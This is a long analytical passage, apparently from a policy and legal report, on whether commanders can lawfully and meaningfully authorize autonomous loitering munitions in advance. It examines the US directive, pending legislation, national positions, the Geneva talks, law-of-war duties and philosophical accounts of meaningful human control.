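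A munition that hunts radars without a link fits none of these exemptions, because it attacks instead of defending and nobody can supervise it. A weapon like the Mini Harpy would also need approval, because its optional autonomous mode disqualifies it from the first exemption. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives wire-guided ones as an example. It probably would not apply to a fiber-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target either.

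The directive requires senior review for autonomous attacks on people but does not ban them. The review applies because the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment.

Developers need new approval if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This rule is the directive's best safeguard against the widening of target classes that Bode and Watts describe. Approval to attack radars in open country should not cover attacks on trucks in a town, and senior regional commanders must ensure that their forces do not use a weapon that way without seeking new approval. But the officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the whole review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no end date for a waiver, whereas a commander's authorization for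 one flight expires within hours.

### The loop that the directive does not mention

The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies by weapon, by type of operation and even by function within one weapon. On that view, a commander can exercise this judgment before launch by choosing the munition and setting the area and time in which it may attack. The requirement therefore permits advance authorization, but it does not specify how much judgment is enough.

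The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that can attack without one. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the policy as stricter than that, saying the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The official may have meant only that a person always launches the weapon and answers for it, since the same statement places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. That is also true of a Harpy. But most people who hear "in the loop" imagine someone approving the strike, so the statement falsely reassures them. It is also hard to reconcile with the targeting doctrine of April 2026, which says completely autonomous systems may become necessary. Doctrine describes how forces expect to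 fight and does not approve any weapon, so the two documents are compatible. But a promise that a human is always in the loop goes beyond both of them.

### The revision that has not appeared

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a new directive. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026. It may be late, or it may have issued one without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security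 issues, so some of the new guidance may never become public.

The revision's likely changes therefore have to be inferred from the order. EPIC, a privacy group, sees the memorandum as removing guardrails, and much of it concerns speed. Agencies are to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could easily include a review by three senior officials at two stages. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably.

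One passage of the memorandum, however, requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can watch what a system does, see the results and step in to correct it. Nobody can do this for a munition whose link is jammed, so the requirement, taken literally, would rule out advance authorization for any AI-guided weapon without a link. The Pentagon is unlikely to read it that way, given the doctrine it has just approved. It could say that a weapon is controllable if people can monitor and correct it whenever the link works, or that limits loaded before launch count as corrective action. The new directive would be the natural place to choose between these readings.

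### What Congress may add

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. The draft would write the Pentagon's review process into law, along with "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would also have to

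- allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an engagement
- include fail-safes that enable manual control
- send controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

These conditions could matter more to a jammed munition than anything in the directive. If they require only that the functions exist, the Mini Harpy could meet them, but the Harpy could not because it has no operator. If the functions must work throughout an attack, no weapon could attack under advance authorization once its link failed. The rule on records is also awkward, because a loitering munition destroys its memory when it strikes. It would have to transmit a record of the reasons for the attack before the dive, possibly through jamming.

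The committee probably did not intend a ban. It also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy, and it took most of the language from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which lists "maximizing autonomy" among its purposes. A sentence in the final bill defining supervision when the link is down would settle the question.

The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually provide the error rates that commanders now have to guess. It would also prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

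None of this is law. On 23 July, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the bill (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-November, after the midterm elections, House and Senate negotiators still had to agree on a text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated.

### Who checks, and who is buying

The Pentagon has few people to carry out the directive's safeguards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that the office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that a working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 steps in the department's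 responsible AI plan remained incomplete.

The GAO also asked officials on ten AI projects, some of them weapons, how they followed the department's principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once forces were using it. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

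Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and not a binding instruction. For autonomous weapons, however, the directive requires the AI to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, and reviewers must confirm that monitoring is in place before a weapon enters service. A weapon should therefore not pass review until officials know that monitoring will happen.

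Testing may get weaker too. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to confirm that autonomous weapons work against a thinking enemy, but the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The department is organizing to buy many more such weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a 7 January deadline for nominating the commander and aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that a new command needs legislation. But *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the president can create the command himself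 but may need Congress for the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants.

The command's approved mission covers building and supplying drones and does not change who may authorize an attack. The command could still affect how commanders write authorizations. The Senate draft would give a similar command responsibility for doctrine, and Deveraux found that land forces have almost no guidance on autonomous weapons. If the new command writes a standard form for engagement boxes and time windows, most American units will probably use it.

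### Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

Other governments publish less, and most of what they do publish leaves room for advance authorization.

Britain comes closest to openly endorsing advance authorization. In 2022 its defence ministry opposed weapons that operate without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement, but said this involvement could take the form of supervising a system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. Britain also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. That promise would not cover a Harpy if "autonomous" keeps its meaning from the 2018 British doctrine that Cherry and Johnson quote, which reserves the word for machines able to understand intent.

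China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its very narrow definition covers only lethal weapons that operate without human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. A radar-hunting weapon with a fixed target library and a time window lacks at least the last two features, so the ban China supported would not cover it.

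Russia opposes any new binding law and argues that existing law is enough. It voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024. A definition Russia offered in the Geneva talks excludes ordnance, and so might take loitering munitions out of the discussion. Russia accepts in its papers that limits on targets, duration and area are among the ways people can keep control, but it holds that each state should choose its own limits.

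Ukraine's policy is easier to find in its forces' practice than in a published rule. In January 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister and now defence minister, called fully autonomous attack drones a logical and inevitable next step. At least one Ukrainian company has since begun work on a fully autonomous guidance kit. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that AI had cut some targeting decisions in the war from hours to minutes. Ukraine's officers have strong reasons to use whatever limits work, but little reason to publish them while Russia could study them.

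| Who | Position | Could a commander send a radar hunter without a link? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Senior approval of the weapon; time and area must match the commander's intentions | Yes, with an approved weapon |
| Britain | Human involvement suited to the context, possibly through limits set beforehand | Apparently yes |
| China | Ban on weapons that combine all five features | Apparently yes |
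| Russia | No new binding law | Yes |
| Ukraine | No detailed public rule | Probably |
| Red Cross proposal | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale, with human supervision | Not if supervision is required throughout |

### The Red Cross's limits and the talks in Geneva

The ICRC's 2021 proposals are stricter than any of these governments' policies. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to limit by law how long, where and at what scale others can be used, so that a person can exercise judgment about a specific attack. These limits would close the gap in the American directive, which lets a commander comply even if the attack they intend is very large. The ICRC recommends a combination of limits but does not make clear whether each must apply in every case. That matters for a munition without a link, which can meet strict limits on time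 and area but not a requirement that supervisors be able to switch it off.

The ICRC gives no figures, and the earlier estimate of false triggers shows why they are difficult to set. For a given error rate and density of look-alikes, the expected number of false triggers depends only on area multiplied by time. A treaty could cap that product at, for example, 100 square-kilometre-hours, which would allow a munition one hour over 100 square kilometres or five hours over 20. In the earlier example, this cap would allow 0.005 expected false triggers in open country but 500 in the town, where 100 look-alikes per square kilometre appeared each hour. At sea, where look-alikes are a hundredth as common as in open country, it would be needlessly strict. Negotiators would need either a separate cap for each kind of place or a limit on expected false triggers, and other governments could not verify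 the latter without seeing a weapon's test results.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Drafts the chair circulated included limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, much as the ICRC had asked. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2026 the members extended the talks by two years, past that deadline, without committing to a binding text. Until at least late 2028, the only binding limits on the size of an engagement box will probably be those that each state sets for its own forces and those that already follow from the law of war.

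## Can the duties of the law of war be met before launch?

The law of war sets no maximum size for an engagement box, but a large box can make it very hard for those planning an attack to fulfil their duties under that law. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never ratified it, but its central rules on attacks also bind them as customary law.

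The duty of distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. Article 41 protects soldiers who clearly surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

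Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule allows some civilian deaths, even ones the attacker foresees.

Article 57 also requires precautions. Planners must "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is military and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They or their forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

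A commander with a working video link can meet all of these duties minutes before a strike. If the munition is out of contact, the commander has to meet them at launch, rely on the software or leave them unmet. How much the commander must do at launch depends partly on what counts as an attack.

### What counts as one attack?

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". It leaves open whether a nine-hour search that ends in a dive becomes an attack when the weapon is launched, when it matches a target or when it dives.

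Suppose a munition searches farmland for a radar. Staff estimate that one in 50 of the places where its crew might park is beside an occupied house, and that a strike there would kill five people. If the commander judges the launch as a whole, the expected harm is 0.1 deaths, which destroying a valuable radar easily justifies. If he must judge each engagement separately, the one beside the house involves five expected deaths, which destroying the radar may not justify. In that case, a person or a sensor has to detect the house before the strike.

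A drone that drops several bombs raises a related problem. If one launch counts as one attack, the commander can add up the value of all its targets, so three isolated radars help to justify hitting an empty truck next to a school. Article 51 limits this in towns by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives as one.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) sets out the main views on what counts as an attack and when it begins. The ICRC treats every strike as a separate attack but says each one begins at activation, so the user must judge in advance every strike that could happen anywhere in the area while the weapon is active. Other lawyers think an attack begins only when the weapon releases force against the target it has selected, and some compare activation to laying a mine. Jonathan Kwik, whom Sari cites, traces much of the dispute over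 the legality of autonomous weapons to this disagreement. He thinks the narrowest view, that each firing is an attack, would essentially rule such weapons out.

Advance authorization raises a legal problem whether the launch or the dive counts as the attack. If the launch is the attack, the crew must direct it at a specific military objective, which is hard to name when nobody has seen a radar in the area they are launching toward. If the dive is the attack, the munition has a specific objective by then, but no person is in contact to judge it.

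### Sari's four elements of verification

Sari, a professor of public international law at the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify into four elements. The attacker must gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable the information is, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object the weapon is about to strike is the one the information describes. Sari calls the last element individuation.

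Sari then compares the Harpy with a weapon based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognizes targets with a camera. Pilots normally assign a target to each SPICE-250 before release, but he imagines a version that searches an area for several classes of target, such as mobile air defences and self-propelled guns.

| Element | Harpy | Searching version of the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Planners before launch, then the radar seeker | Planners before launch, then the camera |
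| Assess reliability | People set the required confidence; software compares signals with a library | People set the required confidence; software compares images with features it has learned |
| Decide that the target is lawful | People, for the whole class | People, for each class |
| Individuate | Munition, which dives at once | Bomb, which ranks several candidates and tracks its choice until impact |

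In both cases, people finish the legal classification before launch, and the weapon then selects the specific object to attack. Sari concludes that people cannot fully meet the duty to verify when they activate the weapon, because it has not yet selected an object to verify. The same applies to proportionality, since nobody can estimate the harm around a target that has not been found.

He bases this on the wording of Article 57, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Mobile rocket launchers may be lawful targets as a class, but that does not establish that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher rather than a lorry. International judges have reasoned similarly. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried a general over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In another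 case, the tribunal's appeals judges refused to let the defence justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. An engagement box is also a zone, so a commander probably cannot defend a strike on a tractor by showing that most vehicles in the box were military.

Sari considers the Harpy's role in identifying targets modest because it confirms a target by the feature that defines the target class, a hostile radar signal. This is too generous, because a signal identifies a type of radar but not its owner, and both sides in Ukraine use S-300 radars. The Harpy also relies on indirect evidence, though less than the SPICE-250 does.

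### How certain the attacker must be

The drafters of the protocol rejected an absolute duty to make sure that targets are military, and required only what is feasible. Governments disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Sari reports that Norway's manual requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, while French and Spanish doctrine demands reasonable certainty. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial, and the United States asks for an honest, good-faith belief. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the risk of a mistake.

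Whether the same software meets these standards can depend on the traffic. In the earlier example, about 2 percent of the software's matches were wrong in a box with one radar and 20 other vehicles, which would satisfy any of the standards. With 500 other vehicles, about a third were wrong. A two-thirds chance of being right is still "more likely than not", but few people would call it reasonable certainty. A commander who leaves verification to software therefore needs to know how much traffic is in the box before he can judge whether the verification is good enough.

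### May a machine do part of a legal duty?

Sari does not conclude that weapons which choose their own targets are illegal, although critics could do so on the grounds that part of the duty remains open after launch. Article 57 binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but he finds nothing in it that requires a person to carry out each step. Software may carry out any element that it can perform to the standard the law sets for people. If people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence, they must take part, all else being equal, unless the military disadvantage of involving them would clearly outweigh the protection it gave civilians.

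The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate legal determinations to machines. Sari replies that every weapon that selects its own targets would then be unlawful, because no person can classify an object before the weapon finds it. Neither the ICRC nor most governments accept that all such weapons are unlawful.

Sari's reply is less decisive than it looks, because the duty covers only what is feasible. A supporter of the ICRC could say that a commander meets it by choosing a place and time in which anything that matches the munition's target profile will be a lawful target. The match would then be a technical step that the commander had already judged safe. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, time and area serve this purpose. The two approaches differ mainly in what a commander must prove after a strike goes wrong. The ICRC's approach requires him to show that he could foresee what the weapon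 would meet, while Sari's requires him to show that the software could verify targets well enough.

### The case against a general ban

Critics also argue that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature because they cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*), Wood (2026) replies that the duty to distinguish falls on the people who use a weapon, as it does with a rifle. The law does ban weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective, but Wood argues that most autonomous weapons can be directed at one. He accepts that an anti-tank weapon may hit farm or construction machinery and that a radar-hunting weapon may hit a civilian radar. He thinks these weaknesses limit where commanders may use such weapons but do not make the weapons illegal.

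Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among its staff. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognizes uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law would require using the drone, since attackers must choose the means that harm fewer civilians. He answers the objection that the drone singles out the cleaners it kills by saying that the attacker is aiming at the command centre in both cases.

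The example is persuasive for a building that people have already identified as a military objective. It does not carry over to a search of farmland, where the area itself is not a target. If the munition strikes a tractor there, the attacker can't justify the strike by saying he was aiming at the field.

Wood's view of what an attack is makes this problem worse for him. He argues that machines cannot act and only "execute processes", so the person who deploys the weapon is the attacker. This makes a human clearly responsible, but it also requires the launch to be aimed at a specific military objective. Sari's approach avoids this difficulty but must rely on the software's performance after launch.

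### Deveraux's framework

Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define good judgment across the whole process of using a weapon, instead of focusing on what an operator can do after launch. His framework has four parts: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions, as soldiers who direct fire for other services do. Commanders at set levels would approve launches, within restrictions such as the checklist described earlier. Investigators would examine every strike on an unintended target.

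Deveraux proposes that if a trained and certified staff plans a lawful attack, the planning itself should count as the "appropriate" human judgment that the American directive requires. As policy, this would give commanders a clear test, but it cannot settle the legal question. A staff could complete every step in the morning, and the munition could still strike a school bus that afternoon. Deveraux writes that planned target areas where civilians might die require a high level of certainty, while less may be enough when enemy forces are overwhelming a position. An advance authorization is a planned attack, so it falls under the stricter requirement.

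### An empty island and a busy town

Two cases make the disagreement easier to judge. In one, a munition spends 20 minutes searching an uninhabited island for an air-defence radar. In the other, it spends nine hours searching 10 square kilometres beside a town for military vehicles.

Assume two look-alikes appear per square kilometre near the town each hour, and the software wrongly accepts 5 percent of them. The camera from the earlier search example would cover such a small box about every four minutes, so it would see nearly all the look-alikes. The table uses the earlier formulas and the same 10 percent hourly hazard that something important changes.

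| Duty | Island, 20 minutes | Town, nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Almost no look-alikes | About nine false triggers |
| Proportionality | Same answer for every possible target, since nobody lives there | A different answer for each vehicle and hour |
| Cancellation | 97 percent chance that nothing important changes | 41 percent chance |

A munition that destroys itself on impact can make only one of those nine mistakes, but it will probably make it early.

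The island search is lawful on nearly any of these views. Staff would still have to check for unmanned civilian equipment, such as a remotely operated radar that tracks shipping. Sari would say that the munition finishes the verification when it matches the signal. The ICRC's method also works, because the commander can realistically foresee every possible strike. Nobody can assess the harm around the actual radar before the munition finds it, but the assessment would be the same wherever on the island the radar stood.

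The search near the town fails on nearly all of them. The commander cannot foresee nine hours of traffic, and the software cannot weigh a truck's military value against the harm to people at a bus stop. Wood leaves room for risky uses when the objective is critical and no more discriminate weapon is available, but an ordinary hunt for trucks does not meet those conditions. Deveraux's possible ban on targeting wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones would also rule out much of that hunt.

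The Pentagon once reached a similar judgment without relying on a treaty argument. It developed and successfully tested the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small powered weapon that searched for vehicles with a laser sensor, but never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary quoted by Deveraux, said leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or the mission grew.

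The legal theories matter more for cases in between, such as a radar that may be parked beside a farmhouse. If the law allows a commander to judge the launch as a whole, he can approve the search on the basis that it would cause an average of 0.1 deaths. If the law requires an assessment at the target, he may approve it only if the munition can recognize the farmhouse and hold off attacking the radar.

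### Cancelling without a link

Article 57 requires planners to verify a target, but its clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must do so. According to the ICRC's commentary on the 1973 draft, which Sari cites, the drafters dealt with planning and launching separately because earlier observations may turn out to be partly wrong and circumstances may have changed profoundly since the planning. A munition without a communications link faces the same problems, but nobody is there to respond to them.

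A commander who gives up the ability to cancel an attack has to justify doing so when he picks the weapon, because he has a duty to choose means that limit civilian harm. This covers most of the gap left by the duty to cancel, which arguably does not arise when nobody can learn of a change, since the change never "becomes apparent." Artillery is lawful even though gunners cannot recall a shell. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition may search for hours. Excusing armies from the duty to cancel whenever they cannot learn of a change would also give them a reason to choose weapons that send back no information.

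Sari describes three ways to meet the duties that remain after launch. People can assess the target, software can assess it, or the designers can program the weapon to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Without a link, people cannot assess the target. Nearly everyone agrees that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and Sari thinks current AI cannot judge it. The remaining option is to break off the attack, which he admits would severely limit the weapon's usefulness.

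Breaking off an attack also requires sensors that can detect the reason to do so. Sari writes that the Harpy abandons its attack automatically if the radar stops transmitting. But the Harpy cannot detect an ambulance beside a radar that is still on. A munition with a camera could reject any target with people or a building within, say, 200 metres, but near a town it would then reject most targets. Some governments would not accept even this, because they hold that a preprogrammed fail-safe or self-destruct mechanism cannot replace the judgment that the law demands.

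Headquarters may also learn of a change, such as refugees entering the box, while the munition is out of reach. It cannot act on the change directly, but it can still try to send a recall, warn the refugees or have the munition shot down. The duty to take feasible precautions arguably requires each of these if it could work. This period without direct control lasts at most 20 minutes in the island case but could last almost nine hours in the town. A commander can shorten it only by closing the window earlier.

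### Who is liable when civilians die?

Civilian deaths alone do not prove a crime. Under the "Rendulic rule", named after a German general whom an American tribunal tried at Nuremberg, judges assess a commander on the information reasonably available when he decided. Wood adds that a weapon's limitations do not excuse its user, who must account for them before using it.

Suppose the commander authorizes the island search on good information, and the munition kills a fisherman who landed ten minutes earlier. Nobody has committed a war crime. The commander's government may not owe compensation either, because Article 91 of the protocol requires it only for violations, though governments sometimes pay families voluntarily.

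If a commander authorizes the search near the town after reading the estimate of nine false triggers, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would have to prove that he intentionally directed an attack against civilians, or launched one knowing that it would cause clearly excessive harm to them. Wood's reasoning suggests that the commander was aiming at military vehicles, so the case would depend on whether he knew the harm would be clearly excessive. Wood acknowledges that the court and some scholars take a stricter view of distinction when an attacker knows that destroying a target must kill the civilians inside it, but he rejects that view because it would reward armies that hide behind hostages. Under either view, the estimate would be the best evidence of what the commander knew.

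Carelessness is much harder to prosecute. A staff officer who forgets to put a hospital on the protected list may face military discipline, but negligence is not enough for these war crimes. A commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime that the commander should have known about and failed to prevent, but a munition cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors cannot use that lower standard for its mistakes. They would have to show that the commander's own decision to launch was criminal. Someone who knew about the refugees and deliberately withheld a recall that could have worked would be easier to charge.

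This leaves many wrongful deaths to investigators rather than courts. Deveraux argues that an unintended strike should always be investigated but not automatically punished. He wants teams with the technical knowledge to find out why a weapon failed, and a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aircraft. These records could also affect later trials. If a report had circulated that the software mistakes combine harvesters for armoured vehicles, a commander who then sent the weapon over farmland at harvest time could not claim that the error was unforeseeable.

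## Does advance authorization keep meaningful human judgment?

A commander can obey the law of war and still leave people unsure whether anyone decided on a particular death. Diplomats at the UN talks discuss this concern as "meaningful human control", a phrase introduced in 2013 by Article 36, the British weapons-law group. The principle is that people, not computers, should control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

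Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" found "control" more precise than "loop" and more active than "judgment", the word in the American directive. They added "meaningful" to exclude a person who merely presses a button when a light goes on. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the phrase also shifted the talks from defining a technology to deciding what role people must play. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes its purpose as avoiding "responsibility gaps", in which no one is responsible for what a system did. But the phrase became popular before anyone had explained how much control is meaningful.

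### Tracking and tracing

The main philosophical answer comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions, which requires that the process behind an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to help an injured neighbour in the street and still be unable to go out, so few people would blame him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and set two conditions for control.

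They call the first condition tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The test is whether it would act differently if the facts were different, for example whether it would hold off if children were standing beside the vehicle. A good record does not show that it would. One program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background.

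The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver who could not control the car is still responsible for the crash because they chose to drink beforehand. If no single person has both kinds of understanding, there is a responsibility gap, even when nobody has acted in bad faith. For example, programmers may know a weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon.

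On this account, a person can be in control without being nearby or acting at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with Peter Asaro, a critic of these weapons who requires a "near-time decision" by a person on each attack. They are closer to Mark Roorda, who argues that a commander keeps control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. But they doubt that procedures are enough, because a commander must also understand how the weapon behaves where it is used and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

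The munition that attacked the surrendered column near the bridge fails the tracking test, since it would have attacked whether or not the crews had given up. A munition with equally limited software might pass the test if it were used over an uninhabited island, where the reasons against attacking that it cannot detect are unlikely to arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of solution. They suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane.

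An attack can pass this test and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it in this sense and is plainly to blame. The account also does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the weapon must respond to them, so two people could accept it and still disagree about the Harpy.

### Where control can act

In a report for the Red Cross and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin and colleagues turn the idea into three kinds of practical measures. Losing the communications link affects each one differently.

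| Measure | Examples | What remains without a link |
|---|---|---|
| On the weapon | Limits on targets, time, area and effects; fail-safes | Everything loaded before launch |
| On the environment | Using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out | Guards and barriers, but no way to tell the munition that they have failed |
| On the human's role | Supervising, stepping in, switching off | Nothing after launch |

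Advance authorization therefore depends entirely on the control measures for the weapon and its surroundings. Boulanin and colleagues accept that relying on these alone can be reasonable when the targets are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and will stay so while the weapon is active. It is not reasonable for a bridge, which may be a military objective only while an army uses it. They conclude that the law seems to require human supervision "in all but the most static and predictable" environments. A radar truck is an intermediate case because it is military wherever it goes but can park next to a house, where an attack could harm civilians.

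### Five premises

The case for advance authorization can be put as an argument with five premises:

1. A person can judge a kind of situation, without judging each instance.
2. The commander knows enough at launch to say that this place and time are of that kind.
3. The situation stays that way until the window closes.
4. The weapon keeps to its limits.
5. Someone answers for the result.

If all five hold, a strike carries out the commander's judgment even though nobody was watching.

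People often make one judgment about a whole class of situations, as legislators do when they set a speed limit. They can also feel responsible for results that come much later, as a gardener does for the harvest six months after planting, an example from Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). But one judgment cannot cover a whole class when its members differ in ways that would change the decision. A missile closing on a warship calls for the same decision nearly every time, but a truck does not, because it may be carrying shells or children. Boulanin and colleagues add that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes a value judgment about a particular case, which no sensor reading can replace.

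The second premise holds only if the commander knows the software's error rate, the conditions in which testers measured it, and an estimate of the civilian traffic in the box. Confidence scores can mislead a commander who lacks this information. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95 percent confidence that it sees an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, so the object could still be a cardboard cut-out. Armies could often fix this problem through training and testing, so if the premise fails, that is more an objection to how a particular army prepares its commanders than to advance authorization itself.

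The third premise weakens with every hour, as in the nine-hour search near the town, where the chance was 41 percent. Engineers can test the fourth premise better than the others, but it establishes the least, since the munition near the bridge kept to all its limits.

Under the fifth premise, a signature is not enough. Boulanin and colleagues hold that a morally responsible person must be able to give reasons for using force and let others contest them. A commander who chose an area and a time window after studying the ground can do that, but one who signed off on an area drafted by software may take the blame without having been in control. Devitt calls such a person a "cooked apple", a sane and well-meaning soldier whose role in the system has become too small for him to know what is going on. Conversely, people who work through a machine may feel less responsible for the outcome, an effect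 that the engineer Mary Cummings calls a "moral buffer".

### A living will for weapons

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers the most developed argument that a decision made beforehand can be a full decision. She compares such a decision to an advance care directive, a document in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Patients began using these in the 1970s, mainly to refuse tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life. The law in many places accepts these decisions even though patients make them long before they take effect and can die as a result.

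Devitt's military version is an "advance control directive". Before writing one, a commander would work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down simulations of very fast weapons and speed up those of slow ones, so that a person could follow each decision. The document would then record the weapon's abilities, the conditions it suits, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for which function. Devitt argues that if using a weapon is justified, there should be a directive explaining why, but she does not claim that a directive makes any particular weapon acceptable.

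Sped-up simulation could show a commander the common targeting errors but could easily miss the rare ones. At 54 times normal speed, a nine-hour search takes ten minutes, so a commander could watch 50 of them in a little over eight hours. In the earlier example of the 2,500-square-kilometre box with a radar in it, 28 percent of searches ended in an attack on a wrong object, so the commander would see about 14 such attacks. In the small box, where the figure was 1.5 percent, the commander would have a nearly even chance of seeing none. Either kind of error appears only if the simulated farmland contains the same tractors as the real farmland.

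Devitt admits that medicine also offers evidence against her proposal. She cites a review that found little connection between care directives and the outcomes that matter to patients, because conditions near death change quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. She warns that anyone planning to use autonomous systems in confusing environments should take this seriously. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to the few functions that people can plan for.

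She also considers the objection that a commander, unlike a patient, does not bear the consequences. She answers that commanders do take a risk, because they may face legal blame or moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or allowed something wrong. But her answer does not address a larger difference: patients decide about their own bodies, while the people in an engagement box have consented to nothing. The law of war lets a commander attack enemy soldiers without their consent, and the comparison with patients adds nothing to that authority. The comparison also does not justify harming a family in an unlisted barn.

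Patients who write care directives can also change their minds. A directive takes effect only when the patient can no longer decide, and she can revoke it until then. After that, a relative or a doctor at the bedside can notice that her condition is not what she had in mind. Commanders whose munition is out of contact can still decide, but if they find good reason to change their minds ten minutes after launch, they have no way to act on it.

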